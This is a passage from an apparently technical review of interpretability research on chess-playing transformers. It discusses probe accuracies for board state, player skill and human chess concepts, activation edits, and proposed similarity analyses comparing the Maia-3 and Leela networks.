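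*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) examines two transformers trained only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. Linear probes decoded the contents of each square, with 13 possible labels, and whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050.

| | 8-layer network | 16-layer network |
|---|---|---|
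| Squares, trained | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares, random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Player rating, trained | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Player rating, random weights | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Best layer for squares | 6 | 12 |
| Best layer for player rating | 8 | 16 |

A Hamming distance should fit best about three quarters of the way through each network, if the pieces affect the activation distances enough. The weighted version is harder to estimate than in Othello because it needs 4,624 weights instead of 184. Most chess squares have 13 possible labels, and those in the first and last rows have fewer because pawns can't be there.

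Karvonen adopted the mine/yours labels from the Othello work, but the probes' accuracy does not show that the chess networks use that coding. One set of probes covered White's moves and another covered Black's, so "mine" always meant the same colour within a set, and black/white labels would have worked equally well. To distinguish the codings, a researcher could train a probe on positions with White to move, test it on positions with Black to move, and score its predictions against both kinds of label.

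As in Othello, the choice between black/white and mine/yours labels has a large effect on the distance between consecutive positions. After White opens with the pawn to e4, the new position differs from the start on 2 squares with black/white labels, but on 33 with mine/yours labels, because the other 31 pieces swap labels. If the mine/yours encoding also mirrors the board from top to bottom on Black's turn, the distance is 2 again, because the two sides begin in mirrored positions.

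Karvonen's edits show that the network uses its representation of the pieces. Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe vector from the activations. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, up from 40.5%. In one example, removing a pawn on c2 also made the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct. The pawns' vectors may overlap, like those of neighbouring squares in Othello-GPT.

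The rating probes suggest that the network encodes player skill, which no distance between states includes. If strong players reach a position in one game and beginners reach it in another, all five distances between the two states are 0, but the network should predict different moves. Adding a vector for high skill also raised the 16-layer network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. An RSA study should compare games between players of similar strength or include a matrix of rating differences, especially when analyzing the last layers.

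### Human concepts in a stronger network

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a much stronger transformer with 270 million parameters. The model takes a written description of the board as input and was trained on a strong engine's judgments. The researchers trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for knights). Their best probes reached about 80% to 85% accuracy for the clearest concepts in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

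Lomasov and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as a drift away from human concepts. Accuracy may instead have been high early on because the probes recognised typical arrangements of pieces, which the network receives as input. Running the same probes on a network with random weights would help to distinguish between these explanations.

They also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, which has the same strategic ideas as standard chess but randomises where the back-row pieces start. Their best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points.

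| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pawn play | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, their probes learned only from ordinary chess, so they may have missed concepts that the network represents differently in Chess960. RSA would avoid this problem because it compares a matrix computed from the Chess960 positions with a concept matrix, without training a probe. If the match with the concept matrix weakened across the layers while the match with evaluation distance strengthened, that would support the interpretation of Lomasov and colleagues.

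Unfamiliar positions also help in comparing the other distances. In Walker and Lyons's experiments, several types of network became almost equally accurate on human games as they grew, but they still differed on random legal games of the same length. Random play also produces combinations of pieces and legal moves that are rare in human games, so researchers have more pairs of positions for which the hypotheses make different predictions.

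### Predicting moves and trying to win

A network trained to predict human moves has to distinguish positions in which people play differently, even if the difference doesn't affect the result. One trained to win has to distinguish positions where the good moves differ, but it doesn't need to represent which mistakes people tend to make. Both have to represent where the pieces are, so Hamming distance should fit the middle layers of each, and the differences between the networks should appear in later layers.

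*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) allows a good test of this. It uses the same basic transformer design for Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and for a network trained on Leela Chess Zero's self-play games. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves correctly, and the other network helped Leela defeat Stockfish in several tournaments.

Each network has a policy head, which gives probabilities for moves, and a value head, which predicts a win, draw or loss. Near the policy head, distances between Maia-3's activations should follow distances between human move probabilities, and those in the Leela network should follow distances between the probabilities its engine assigns after searching. Near the value head, evaluation distance should fit the Leela network well. For Maia-3, the difference in expected result between players of the given ratings is a better prediction, because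 a beginner may fail to win a winning position.

Lin and colleagues' study of the Leela network provides some evidence for these predictions. In a late layer, one feature mostly responds to positions that the network evaluates as nearly won, and another to positions that it evaluates as nearly lost. Over successive layers, the information that affects a move also becomes concentrated on the move's starting and ending squares. Two positions with the same best move might therefore become more similar on those squares even if their evaluations differ.

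These networks keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researcher has to decide how to combine the lists. Joining them preserves the location of every piece and move. Averaging them loses much of that detail, but it matches how the value head in Monroe and colleagues' design processes the board. The same layer could therefore fit move distances better with joined lists and evaluation distance better with averages.

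Maia-3 also receives both players' ratings and the seven previous positions, and the past positions substantially improved its predictions of human moves. To compare it with the Leela network, a researcher should hold the ratings constant and give both networks the same recent positions. The networks also differ in size (79 million parameters against 191 million), so smaller copies trained for each task would make a cleaner comparison.

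The mate pair could show whether Maia-3's activations depend on how strong the players are. A beginner might play the rook to e8 on both boards because the move gives check, while a strong player would see that it wins on only one. If the activations follow expected human behaviour, those for the two boards should be farther apart when the researcher gives Maia-3 high ratings than when the ratings are low.
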